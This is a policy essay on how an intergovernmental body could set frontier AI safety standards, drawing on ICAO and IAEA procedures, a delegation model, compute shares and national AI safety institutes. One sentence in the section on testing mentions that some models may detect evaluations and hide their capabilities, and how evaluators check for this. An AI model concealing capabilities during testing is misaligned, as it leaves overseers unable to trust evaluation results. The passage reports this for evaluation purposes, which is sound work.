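# Uneven Frontier AI Expertise Across States and an Intergovernmental Standards Body

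## What an international safety standards body needs from its member states

Several governments want an international institution to set safety standards for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Two existing agencies are the usual models. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets technical rules for international flight and has 193 member states. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes safety standards for nuclear installations and radioactive material, though it is better known for inspecting nuclear programmes. No intergovernmental body with worldwide membership yet sets binding safety standards for frontier AI.

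National authorities, rather than ICAO or the IAEA, certify airlines and license reactors. A standard from either agency therefore works only where a state has a competent regulator, meaning one with the legal powers, staff and technical skill to apply the standard to the firms it oversees. An AI standards body modeled on either agency would depend on national regulators in the same way. Following a single rule through each agency is the easiest way to see how much a state must do.

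### A distress-tracking rule at ICAO

ICAO's technical rules are called Standards and Recommended Practices, or SARPs. ICAO manages more than 12,000 of them, in 19 annexes to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that set up the organisation. One is Standard 6.18.1 in the annex on aircraft operation, which was prompted by the disappearance of Malaysia Airlines flight 370 in March 2014. Under this Standard, a new aeroplane of more than 27,000 kg must automatically transmit its position at least once a minute when it is in distress, which ICAO defines as a state that could end in an accident if nobody corrects it. Paragraph 6.18.2 also covers aeroplanes above 5,700 kg, but it uses "should" instead of "shall", which makes it a Recommended Practice and not a Standard.

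Proposals for ICAO standards can come from accident investigations, ICAO's Assembly, regional bodies, individual states or industry, according to Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard*. States and industry then supply a group of specialists to do the drafting. This stage is best documented for a companion amendment of 2019, on what airlines must do with distress signals. According to the file reproduced in ICAO's *Global SAR Update* (2020), the secretariat wrote the proposal with an advisory group on distress systems, and the Flight Operations Panel, one of ICAO's expert panels, reviewed it before it went further.

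A draft next goes to the Air Navigation Commission. States nominate its nineteen members, who have aeronautical expertise, and ICAO's Council appoints them. The members act independently of the states that nominated them, according to ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission*. They normally hold three sessions a year, each nine weeks long with a three-week recess, so a state whose nominee is appointed gives up a specialist for much of the year.

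The Commission reads a draft twice, and between the readings ICAO sends every member a "State letter" with the text and a request for comments. For the distress rule, the first reading was in January 2015, the State letter went out in May, the second reading was in October, and the Council adopted the rule in March 2016 (Marin, 2016, *Aircraft Tracking GADSS Update*).

Ordinary member states can comment on a rule's wording by replying to the State letter. In the 2019 letter, ICAO told states that it would record the answer "no comments" as "no indication of position" and that it might disregard comments arriving after the three-month deadline. The distress rule aims to place an accident site within a radius of six nautical miles. If nobody in a ministry can judge whether that figure is right, the ministry can answer "no comments" or not reply at all, and the process continues without its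 input.

The Council, made up of 36 states, adopts amendments. According to a European Union document on EU Monitor that summarises the treaty, an amendment then takes effect within three months, or a longer period if the Council sets one, unless a majority of all member states register their disapproval. States that do not respond are therefore counted as consenting. The distress rule took effect in July 2016.

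To get transmitters into aeroplanes, each state still has to write ICAO's rule into its own law and check that airlines follow it. The European Union did this in its regulation on air operations, according to *ICAO Global Aeronautical Distress & Safety System (GADSS) and Autonomous Distress Tracking*, by the airlines' trade association, IATA. But the wording changed. Aviation Week's *ICAO Postpones Distress Tracking Mandate* notes that the European text refers to an accident that severely damages the aeroplane, whereas ICAO's refers to an aircraft in distress.

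A state whose rules depart from a Standard must notify ICAO, which is called filing a difference. When the Standard is an amendment, the state has sixty days from adoption to do so. The United States filed a difference against 6.18.1. FAA's *GEN 1.7*, the American list of such departures, cites equipment that US rules already require, which broadcasts an aircraft's position and, together with existing surveillance, gives pilots and controllers precise positions in real time. The United States has some of the deepest aviation expertise in the organisation, and it had a technical case for declining the rule as written. A state without engineers would have struggled to make that case, whatever its airlines thought of the rule.

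The deadline also moved. The original text covered aeroplanes that received their first individual certificate of airworthiness from January 2021. After states discussed their readiness at ICAO's 2019 Assembly and ICAO consulted them and the industry, the Council postponed the date to January 2023. In July 2022 it changed the rule again. Under the current text in ICAO's *ADS Guidance*, aeroplanes first certified from January 2024 had until January 2025 to comply. IATA still expected airlines to have up to about 750 non-compliant aircraft in service at some point in 2025, because manufacturers had not finished the equipment. Many states were granting exemptions.

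In a paper for ICAO's 2022 Assembly, the United States and Thailand suggested that new Standards may miss their dates because the people who draft them misjudge how hard they are to implement. That seems right for this Standard. Its drafters could consult the world's aviation specialists and were still wrong about the date by four years, mostly because of a question that only the manufacturers could have answered.

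### A licensing guide at the IAEA

The IAEA's safety standards have three tiers, from top to bottom: a short statement of fundamental principles, requirements, and detailed guides. The IAEA describes a consensus process that takes several years. The guide on licensing nuclear installations is a good example because its readers are regulators.

Under the IAEA's procedural manual, *Step by Step Preparation and Review Process* (2020), work on a new text begins with a "document preparation profile", a proposal explaining what the text is for. IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (May 2022) proposes a full revision of the 2010 licensing guide. It names six committees to review the work: the agency's committee on nuclear security guidance and all five safety standards committees, which cover nuclear safety, radiation, transport, waste and emergency preparedness.

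The committees approve a profile before drafting starts, and the Commission on Safety Standards, the body above them, also reviews it. IAEA staff and outside experts then write the text. Under IAEA's *Terms of Reference of the Safety Standards Committees*, the committees must approve the draft before it goes to member states for comment, and again before final endorsement. The licensing guide reached the comment stage in 2025. WNTI's *Drafts Safety Standards posted for official comment by Member States*, a notice from a nuclear transport industry body, gives the deadline as 25 May 2025, almost exactly three years after the profile. After the comment period, the draft goes to the committees and the Commission for a second round, and then the Director General or the Board of Governors endorses it, according to IAEA's training slides (IAEA, 2025).

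A finished IAEA guide is not law in any country. A regulator may copy it into national rules, use it as a checklist when drafting a licence, or ignore it, and the state need not tell the IAEA which. The standards do bind the IAEA in its own operations, and states in projects that the IAEA assists. The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2023) for another guide notes that the agency's fundamental principles make regulating safety a national responsibility.

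Helping to write standards takes more money and staff time than reading them. The IAEA's five standards committees are open to every member state. Each normally meets twice a year, for up to five working days, in English, and the state that nominates a member normally pays. A state with a seat on all five could face fifty working days of meetings a year. The IAEA also expects members to consult at home beforehand and bring a national view, so a state needs people at home to consult. States that cannot manage this can instead have a "corresponding member", who generally stays away from meetings but receives the documents and can comment in writing.

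### What "binding" amounts to

People often call ICAO's Standards binding and the IAEA's voluntary. That is roughly correct, though a state can decline an ICAO Standard if it gives notice, as the American difference on distress tracking shows. The more useful contrast is that a state that does nothing takes on an obligation under an ICAO Standard but not under an IAEA one.

Pressure to follow an ICAO Standard can also come from other countries. IATA warned airlines that countries on a route, including those they only fly over, could restrict aircraft without the distress equipment. A nuclear licensing guide doesn't carry the same pressure because reactors don't travel between countries.

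The ICAO default is hard on states with limited administrative capacity. To file a difference, a state must compare a new Standard with its national law line by line within weeks. An ICAO working paper reported that some states lack an effective process for this, and that states needed more guidance, with examples, on what counts as a difference. A state without such a process can be in breach without knowing it, and ICAO can't distinguish its silence from compliance without checking.

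A frontier AI body would face the same choice between making its rules binding or voluntary by default. Binding rules would give states without a regulator duties they cannot carry out. Voluntary rules would avoid this problem, but the states that most need help may adopt none of them, and neither may states that prefer not to regulate their own developers.

### Writing a standard and applying it

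Both procedures require national expertise for two different jobs, writing a rule and applying it. Writing the distress rule took people who knew which flight behaviours come before a crash and how a transmitter could keep working after the aircraft loses electrical power. Applying it takes a regulator who can amend the national rules, establish when an individual aeroplane received its first certificate, check that it has an approved system and decide whether an airline deserves an exemption. This work also takes skill, but it is mostly legal and administrative, and a state can do it without anyone able to design the transmitter.

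Aviation makes this easier by letting one state rely on another. The state of design is the state responsible for the organisation that designed an aircraft type, and its regulator certifies the design first. When a new aeroplane is exported, the exporting state usually certifies that it conforms to the approved design. Where the two countries have an agreement, the certificate also confirms that the aircraft meets the importing state's own requirements. ICAO's guidance on the distress rule covers nine such cases, and in two of them the exporting state hands over the final airworthiness certificate on the importing state's behalf. A country that has never built an airliner can apply 6.18.1 in this way. Similarly, a country planning its first reactor can organise its licensing around the IAEA guide even if it has never sent anyone to a committee.

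ICAO's Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme examines whether states can oversee safety, and the results differ widely. A state that applies rules without helping to write them also accepts other people's assumptions about what is affordable and how soon. A state can comment on a draft without being able to design the rule itself, but it needs someone who can tell whether the rule would work at home.

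### Building, evaluating and regulating frontier AI

Talk of a country's "AI capacity" runs together three abilities that matter differently to a standards body.

Training a frontier AI model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, the electricity to run them, a great deal of money, and engineers who have done it before. Companies have this ability, but governments mostly do not.

Evaluating a model means finding out what it can do and whether its safeguards hold, for instance whether it gives real help to someone making a biological weapon. This takes specialists and computing power, though far less than training does, as well as access to the model, which the developer controls. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes to do this work, some under other names.

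To regulate, a state must be able to hold a firm to a rule. This requires a law that applies to the firm, an authority with enough staff to enforce that law, and enough expertise within the authority to recognize when the firm's evidence is poor.

A state can have frontier AI developers, skilled evaluators or regulatory powers without having the other two. It might be home to a leading developer but have no law that lets it stop a release. It might have a respected testing institute but no companies training frontier models, or pass a strict statute and then fail to hire anyone who can understand a test report. Writing a frontier AI standard mainly requires the knowledge of developers and evaluators. Applying one requires regulators, and how much evaluation they must also do depends on the form of the rule. A lawyer can check that a company has published a safety plan, but checking that a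 model falls below a threshold of dangerous capability requires a laboratory, either the regulator's own or one in another state that the regulator has reason to trust. In aviation, export certificates are an established way for one state to rely on another's judgement, but frontier AI has no agreed equivalent.

Proposals for an international AI body tend to assume that its member states already have working regulators. In *Global Governance* (2024), a volume on ICAO, the IAEA and similar bodies as models for AI, the AI developer Microsoft describes three layers of governance: industry standards, domestic regulation and international institutions. The international layer complements domestic regulation, so it has little to build on in a country without a working regulator. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review covering 49 proposals for new AI bodies, cautions that analogies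 with organisations founded decades ago can underestimate how much global governance has changed since. The review is discussing states' appetite for new treaties and institutions, but such analogies can also mislead about states' expertise.

ICAO and the IAEA assume that many countries have a regulator able to apply the rules, and that enough of those countries can spare specialists to help write the rules. Only a few companies can build frontier AI systems, and nearly all of them are American or Chinese, so a regulator in any other country may have to apply a standard to models it did not help build and cannot test without the developer's consent.

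## Arguments for and against letting expert states lead

Few countries can build frontier AI, so one option is for those countries to write the safety standards and for other countries to apply them. Several published designs for an international AI body partly follow this approach by giving the leading states extra seats, a head start or a forum of their own. The main arguments given for this are that the leading states know more, can move faster, and may refuse to join on any other terms.

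### Accuracy, speed and consent

The claim about knowledge is easiest to judge against a specific rule, such as a compute threshold. Many proposals would regulate any model trained with more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that training requires. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggested 10²⁴ FLOP, but noted that any such number becomes outdated as better algorithms produce more capable models with the same amount of computing. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has to know how efficient the best algorithms are, and the people with that knowledge work for a few companies.

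But the regulator may not need the companies' secrets. As the same authors observe, someone who knows how much computing went into each model and how the models scored on standard tests can estimate efficiency without seeing any algorithm. Engineering knowledge also doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable or how soon a small ministry could enforce the rule, and the experts behind ICAO's distress-tracking standard misjudged its timing badly.

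On speed, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argue in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that urgent risks may at first need smaller groups of frontier states, with wider membership where long-term consensus matters more. The existing global route is slow. The main international committee on AI standards is run by ISO and IEC, two private standards organisations made up of national bodies. According to Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, they typically revise a standard every five years. Still, consulting widely may take less time than people assume. Of the two years between flight 370's disappearance and ICAO's distress rule, consulting every member took only about five months. Ho and colleagues also concede that a group of like-minded states may find it harder to enlist other countries later.

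Trager and colleagues warn that powerful states may stay out of a body that gives them no special influence. Without the United States or China, an AI standards body would have few frontier developers to regulate. This argument from consent is the hardest to answer, because it holds even if the leading states are wrong about the rules.

*The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations* (Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, 2026) uses a game-theoretic model to derive a limit to this argument. In the model, an agency's staff recommend projects, and a dominant state and the other members decide whether to fund them. The other members do best by conceding the dominant state a large share of the votes, because its support makes the staff more willing to propose projects. But if that share grows too large, the staff stop serving the other members, who then have little reason to stay. The model was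 developed with development banks in mind. A safety body has fewer benefits to hand out, so the result applies only loosely, but its members could also leave if they got nothing from belonging.

### Self-interest, legitimacy and compliance

The most obvious objection is that expert states will write rules that suit themselves. Ho and colleagues note that the geopolitical rewards of AI may make states reluctant to regulate it properly, and that opponents of regulation already appeal to national competitiveness. An expert state could also regulate too strictly, by backing licensing rules so demanding that only its own established companies can meet them.

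One reply is that the expert states are rivals and can expose each other's self-serving clauses. Trager and colleagues think the interests of the permanent members of the UN Security Council are less aligned in AI than in nuclear power and aviation. If so, American and Chinese experts would have good reason to scrutinize each other's clauses, but also to block sensible ones.

Legitimacy is a separate concern, because states may see even a technically sound rule as an imposition. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick expect the rich market democracies to pursue stricter standards among themselves, and warn that poorer countries may see this as privileged powers imposing their standards once again. They propose including democracies from the Global South, above all India, while the standards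 are still being developed. But a legitimate body can still fail to protect anyone, and Klein and Patrick also give the best argument against including every state from the start. Given present rivalries, they expect universal negotiations to produce lowest-common-denominator results that hardly go beyond the voluntary recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO's members adopted in 2021.

The third worry is that states with no say will not comply. Trager and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of clubs. The best counterexample is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to combat money laundering. According to Ho and colleagues, many states that are not full members adopt FATF standards because they think the standards serve their own interests. Klein and Patrick give another reason, which is that banks tend to reduce their business with countries on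 FATF's blacklist. So states do follow rules they had no part in writing when something they need depends on it. They may not follow them well, however, and FATF's assessors check both whether authorities have passed the rules and whether they carry them out.

How much compliance matters also depends on the rule. A standard for training frontier models would mostly bind American and Chinese companies, so for now a government elsewhere could ignore it without doing much harm. A standard for securing finished models would need compliance from more countries, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one, and many more countries could end up hosting a copy.

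### A simple model of when to defer

Economists have studied a choice similar to the one facing a state without expertise. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, concluded that a decision-maker should hand control to a better-informed agent with different aims, rather than ask the agent for advice, as long as the conflict of aims is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty.

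A stripped-down version needs only two numbers. Suppose that rules lie along a line from lax to strict, and that one point on the line, θ, is best for the state. The state doesn't know where θ is. Its best guess is right on average, but the error has a variance of σ². The expert knows θ but prefers a rule that differs from it by b, and will choose θ + b if the state defers. If the state's loss is the square of the distance between the actual rule and θ, then:

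- choosing alone costs σ² on average;
- deferring costs b²;
- the state should defer when b² < σ².

One step along the line represents a tenfold change in the computing threshold. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposed international thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a spread of four steps, so a ministry without specialists could easily be wrong by several steps. The values below are illustrative.

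| State's uncertainty (σ) | Expert's difference (b) | Loss from deferring (b²) | Loss from choosing alone (σ²) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 | Defer |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 9 | Choose alone |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | Choose alone |
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 1 | Choose alone |

In the last two rows, capacity-building has cut the state's uncertainty from 3 to 1. The state now does better choosing alone in both cases, but training helps it more when it has good reason to distrust the expert. When their preferences were close (b = 2), the state had been deferring to the expert, and its loss falls from 4 to 1. When their preferences were far apart (b = 4), the state was already choosing alone, and its loss falls from 9 to 1.

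A programme that only partly closes a state's expertise gap can bring it no benefit. Suppose b = 2 and the programme cuts σ from 3 to 2.5. The state would now lose 6.25 by choosing alone, so it still defers and loses 4, under the same rule as before, even though its officials have learned a good deal.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the expert knows the right answer and that the state knows what the expert wants, but neither assumption is safe for frontier AI. The UK's AI Security Institute, which Scholefield and colleagues quote, has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Errors in the expert's knowledge and doubt about the expert's motives each add their variance to the loss from deferring. If b = 2 in the first row of the table is only the state's average estimate, and these two sources of uncertainty are independent with a combined variance of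 more than 5, the loss from deferring exceeds 9 and the state should choose alone.

A state can also defer within limits. Laussel and Long (2019) studied voters who must delegate to a politician whose preferences they do not fully know, and found that the voters do best to set a floor and a cap and let the politician choose anything in between. The range should widen with uncertainty about the state of the world and narrow with uncertainty about the politician's bias. A government could treat an AI compute threshold the same way, for example by accepting any value the experts propose between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP.

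Dessein found that keeping a veto usually leaves the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict of aims is extreme, though a veto looks like an even simpler safeguard. A likely reason is that an expert who fears a veto proposes what will pass, so the decision-maker learns less from the proposal about what the expert knows.

A state could also listen to the experts and still decide for itself, which is the alternative Dessein compared with delegation. As Foerster and Habermacher summarise the result, a decision-maker whose aims differ considerably from the expert's may prefer to keep authority and accept noisy advice. So the state in the second row of the table need not ignore the expert altogether.

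Governments have difficulty getting advice they can believe, even from an international body. Fang and Stone, in *International Organizations as Policy Advisors*, note that such a body does not bear the burden of the policies it recommends, so governments have reason to suspect it of exaggerating. In their model, a warning leads a government to hand the decision to a domestic expert. The government can believe the warning only if its own experts probably favour more extreme precautions than the international body does, because the body would then hesitate to empower them without good cause. This odd result depends on the details of the model, but the mechanism requires domestic experts, so a country without any cannot use it.

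The two-number model also covers only one state, so it leaves out the harm that one country's lax rule does to its neighbours. It omits the cost of training and the value of having had a say. And it includes only one expert, whereas a real government could consult American, Chinese and British specialists and learn from their disagreements.

### Three proposals and what they would require

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions instead of firms. To earn a certificate, a state would have to write the international standards into its law and show that it can enforce them. Participating states would then refuse imports whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also withhold exports of advanced chips.

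In the proposed version, the standards would require each state to license frontier models, the firms that train them and large data centres, for instance those with more than 1,000 specialised chips. A country with no frontier developer might never license a model or a developer, but it would still need the law and might well need to inspect a data centre. If it could not do so, it could ask the organisation to monitor firms on its behalf and impose any penalties itself. This is a sensible division of labour because it separates the scarce technical skill from the legal power that only a state has. It would also spare small countries the cost of building and securing a technical agency.

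The arrangement does less for a country worried about models built elsewhere. Leading states would keep inspecting their own companies, mainly because international inspectors might learn trade secrets and pass them on. The organisation would judge whether the American or Chinese regulator was doing its job, but would not test the models itself. Trager and colleagues also consider letting a state recommend a standard without explaining the technical reasons for it, much as governments share intelligence with the IAEA while hiding their sources. They admit that such a recommendation may persuade fewer people. In the delegation model's terms, the other members would have to guess b from the recommendation alone.

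The sanctions are also uneven in their effects. Refusing a certificate to a small country would do little harm to the other members, while refusing one to the United States or China would cut those members off from much of the world's frontier AI. Trager and colleagues recognise a related weakness: if certification required participating states to enforce the trade restrictions, the departure of a few key markets could lead others to leave in turn.

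Ho and colleagues describe an Advanced AI Governance Organization in less detail. It would set standards, help states put them into practice and perhaps monitor compliance, by methods ranging from self-reporting to inspections of large data centres. A state with no frontier developer would mainly have to adopt the standards. In return, its regulator would not have to work out which safety rules are necessary, and the state might get financial help or access to advanced AI. Ho and colleagues leave open the central question of what process would be both legitimate and effective while still attracting the states that matter. People from frontier AI companies co-wrote both their paper (Google DeepMind and OpenAI) and Trager's (Microsoft), though this doesn't make the proposals wrong.

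Fort proposes three groupings in which AI safety institutes could help write standards. The first is the original signatories of the Seoul Declaration, a 2024 statement on AI safety by ten countries and the European Union. The second adds China, but could be limited to the United States and China. The third is the existing ISO/IEC committee, which in August 2024 had 39 participating and 26 observing members.

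| Grouping | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| United States and China, with or without the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Globally inclusive | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability, the study of how models work inside |

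Fort's ratings are judgments, and the high ratings for expertise depend on institutes that mostly had no mandate to set standards and would have needed more staff. The three groupings could also work in parallel, with the signatories drafting a standard and later submitting it to ISO and IEC.

A state outside the first two groupings, with no developer and no institute, has no role until the standard is finished. Fort expects such states to copy the standard because of the institutes' reputation. In the third grouping, the same state has an equal vote, and countries such as Rwanda and the Philippines already take part. But national standards bodies are mostly generalists that collect the views of domestic interested parties, and Fort worries that industry could capture them. A safety institute could help counter industry's influence by advising its national body. A country without an institute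 lacks that help, and it would often have to pay to read the finished standard, since ISO and IEC sell most of theirs.

Later work has filled one of these gaps. Scholefield and colleagues review work by researchers who recommend regional institutes for states that lack the expertise to audit models. These researchers also expect that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in their own jurisdiction, and would therefore have to accept one another's results. A regional institute in a part of the world without frontier developers would solve the staffing problem but not the problem of access to models for these tests. Scholefield and colleagues go further and propose a treaty under which a network of institutes could pause dangerous development, a power over developers that Fort's groupings do not provide.

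Others doubt that any new institution is feasible soon. Klein and Patrick, in the Carnegie Endowment paper, expect a patchwork of overlapping bodies with different members, and see some merit in this because each body can choose the participants it needs. But a country with few specialists would have more meetings to staff, and better-resourced states could use whichever forum suits them.

### Seats for experts, regions and leading states

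A standards body has to turn these arguments into rules about who sits on which committees. It can appoint experts in a personal capacity, as ICAO does with its Air Navigation Commission. Fort describes a similar ideal for ISO/IEC working groups, where specialists are supposed to set national interests aside. But if most people who understand frontier models work in two countries, many of them for the companies concerned, a committee chosen purely on merit will come largely from those two countries, even if its members promise to be independent.

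Regional quotas would guarantee that each region is represented, at some risk to competence. Trager and colleagues suggest them for the organisation's staff, who would serve limited terms. A region with few specialists may send a diplomat who cannot follow the technical argument, or send its only good evaluator and leave nobody at home to apply the rules.

Some bodies split the work to use both methods. For an AI body modelled on the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, Ho and colleagues recommend broad geographic representation where members make the main decisions and mostly scientists in the working groups. They also point to the IPCC's procedure for key documents, in which governments must all agree to the text line by line but may only make changes consistent with the scientists' underlying report. This stops a majority from voting away a finding, but it depends on having settled science to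 check the changes against, which climate research has and AI safety so far lacks.

Reserved seats would favour the leading states most. According to Trager and colleagues, the outgoing board of the IAEA gives seats to the ten countries it judges most advanced in atomic technology. They suggest something similar for AI, balanced by a voice for other affected states. Unlike permanent seats, these can pass to newcomers, but the incumbents decide who qualifies. Weighted votes would also favour the leaders, and so would consensus, even though it sounds egalitarian. At the World Bank, where the United States holds about 16% of the votes, directors rarely vote, but Malis and colleagues describe how the chair informally counts voting weights before declaring agreement.

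Malis and colleagues also find that a dominant state gains less from extra votes when the agency's own staff are highly expert, because other members then follow the staff's recommendations. In their model, too much staff expertise can lead the dominant state to leave. An AI body that hired excellent evaluators to help its weaker members might therefore have more trouble keeping its strongest members, and reserving seats for them might not be enough.

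If the body reserved seats for advanced states, it would also have to define "advanced". Counting frontier developers would favour the United States and China. Counting skilled evaluators would help the United Kingdom, and counting working regulators might produce a different list.

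## How many states have frontier AI capacity

Three abilities matter to a standards body, namely building, evaluating and regulating frontier AI. The ability to build it is much easier to measure than the other two, because the chips used for training appear in customs records and company accounts.

### Computing power

The most widely used figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), a study of the largest known AI clusters (groups of chips linked to work on the same job). The United States had about 75% of these clusters' total performance and China had 15%. Epoch AI, a research group tracking the AI industry, gives the same shares for May 2025 and says that Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in scientific supercomputing, now play only a marginal role.

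For a later estimate, published in October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records and data on domestic production to work out where AI chips have ended up. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The other 18% or so has gone to the rest of the world. The 18% share does not show growth from the 10% of May 2025, because the earlier figure came from a list of the largest known clusters. Such a list misses chips in smaller data centres, which may make up more of the total in countries without giant technology companies.

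| What is counted | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of the largest known AI clusters, May 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| AI computing power since 2022, by where the chips went | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |
| Notable AI models produced in 2025 | 59 | 35 | 13 |

China's share is the least certain of these numbers. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using Epoch AI's cluster data, treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound because they include only verified systems and little is public about China's computing infrastructure. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. Trade statistics offer some support for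 these estimates, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports.

If the customs-based estimate missed every smuggled chip, China's true share would be closer to 15% than 10%, still far below that of the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

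Many more countries have at least some AI chips within their borders. Researchers at Oxford University counted 32 that host AI data centres. More countries will probably become major hosts, since Epoch AI's 2025 list of planned sites includes campuses of a gigawatt or more in France, India, Saudi Arabia and South Korea.

Hosting is a weak sign of technical capacity, however, because the chips may belong to a foreign company. The largest campus on Epoch AI's list is in Abu Dhabi, where the Emirati company G42 is to build the site and run it in partnership with several American firms. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. This is close to the share located in the United States, but the similarity is a coincidence, because some of the five companies' chips are abroad and some chips in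 the United States belong to other firms, such as SpaceX. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

A country that hosts a data centre has jurisdiction over the building. This would matter under the certification scheme that Trager and colleagues propose, because each state would license its own large data centres. About thirty countries might then need an inspector who understands such a site, although very few of them have a company that has trained a frontier model.

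### Models and the people who make them

China looks closer to the United States when one counts notable models instead of chips. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the first report of a United Nations panel of 40 experts, takes the figures in the table's last row from Stanford University's AI Index. But "notable" is a much looser label than "frontier". A notable model can be small or specialised, so the 13 models from the rest of the world might include no frontier models.

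Weighting each model by the computing power used to train it gives a closer measure of frontier capacity. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, the writer Dror Poleg did this using Epoch AI's database of notable models, with data up to August 2026, and divided multinational projects among the countries involved. The United States and China accounted for nearly all the estimated training compute.

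Companies elsewhere also train large models. The UN panel mentions Mistral in Europe, Falcon in the United Arab Emirates, GigaChat and YandexGPT in Russia, and projects in India, Japan and South Korea. The engineers who built these models know how large training runs work and what tends to go wrong. That experience would be useful on a drafting committee even though their models are not the most capable.

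But companies hold nearly all of this knowledge. Private firms produced 91% of the notable models of 2025, and Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of the computing power in AI clusters rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. An American official on a standards committee might have no more first-hand knowledge of a training run than a colleague from a country with no AI industry, unless a developer had chosen to share that information.

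Researchers are harder than chips to assign to a country. The UN panel lists engineering talent, data and computing power among the inputs that a few firms in a few countries control. An engineer at Google DeepMind's headquarters in London lives in Britain but works for an American group, so either country could count her as national talent. Neither government could send her to a committee without her employer's agreement, and she could move to another country next year.

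A few places matter to frontier AI mainly through the chip industry. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the chips themselves. Each has at least 80% of its market, according to the UN panel. ASML's position gives the Dutch government some leverage over chip supplies, but skill in making chips helps little in judging whether a model is safe.

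### Testing without building

Britain is the clearest case of a state that evaluates frontier AI much better than it builds it. Google DeepMind is its only frontier developer. But in a 2026 job notice, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, its AI Security Institute describes itself as the world's largest and best-funded team working on advanced AI risks.

The institute has more than 100 technical staff, including former senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and has put over £15 million into research grants. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). It tests leading models before their release and has published an evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits these tests with finding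 dozens of vulnerabilities.

These staff are expensive. Most offers from the institute fall between £65,000 and £145,000, outside the pay framework that normally covers government technologists. At the top of the range, a "technical allowance" of £70,395 nearly doubles the base salary of £74,605. The institute still pays less than the private sector. A poorer country would have to compete for the same few people, including its own graduates.

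The tests can also cost a great deal. In July 2026, the institute warned that estimates of a model's cyber abilities depend on how much computing power the testers use, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A small state's institute with little money could test the same model as the British institute and wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

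Money and staff are also not enough without access to models. The British institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In September 2026, the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access returned after 17 days. Until then, Britain's expertise was of little use for testing new American models before release.

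Even an institute with access may not learn everything a model can do. Government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, according to the UN panel. Some models may also be able to detect testing and could then hide their capabilities. Evaluators can check for this by looking for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, but for closed models this requires deeper access than developers usually give outsiders.

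Cavanaugh and Camilleri count bodies similar to the British institute in ten other countries, including France and Japan. The count is a poor measure of how good they are, because a small office that has never tested an unreleased model counts as much as the British institute. Britain has often helped set up the other institutes, and several of them, including the American one, use Inspect, Britain's free software for running evaluations. A new institute that uses Inspect does not have to build all its own tools, but it still has to find people who can design a good test and interpret the results.

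Some useful evaluation is much cheaper, and small states may be better placed to do it. The UN panel notes that models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little digital text than in English. Safeguards may also miss local forms of misuse, such as an East African scam built around mobile money. Machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language spoken by 7 to 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. A team of native speakers could find such faults without a large computing budget, and probably faster than a team in London. An international standard would need this kind of evidence, which a count of institutes that test unreleased frontier models leaves out.

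### Studying open-weight models

Outsiders can also study frontier AI indirectly, by downloading a slightly less advanced model. The developers of an open-weight model publish its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). The AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

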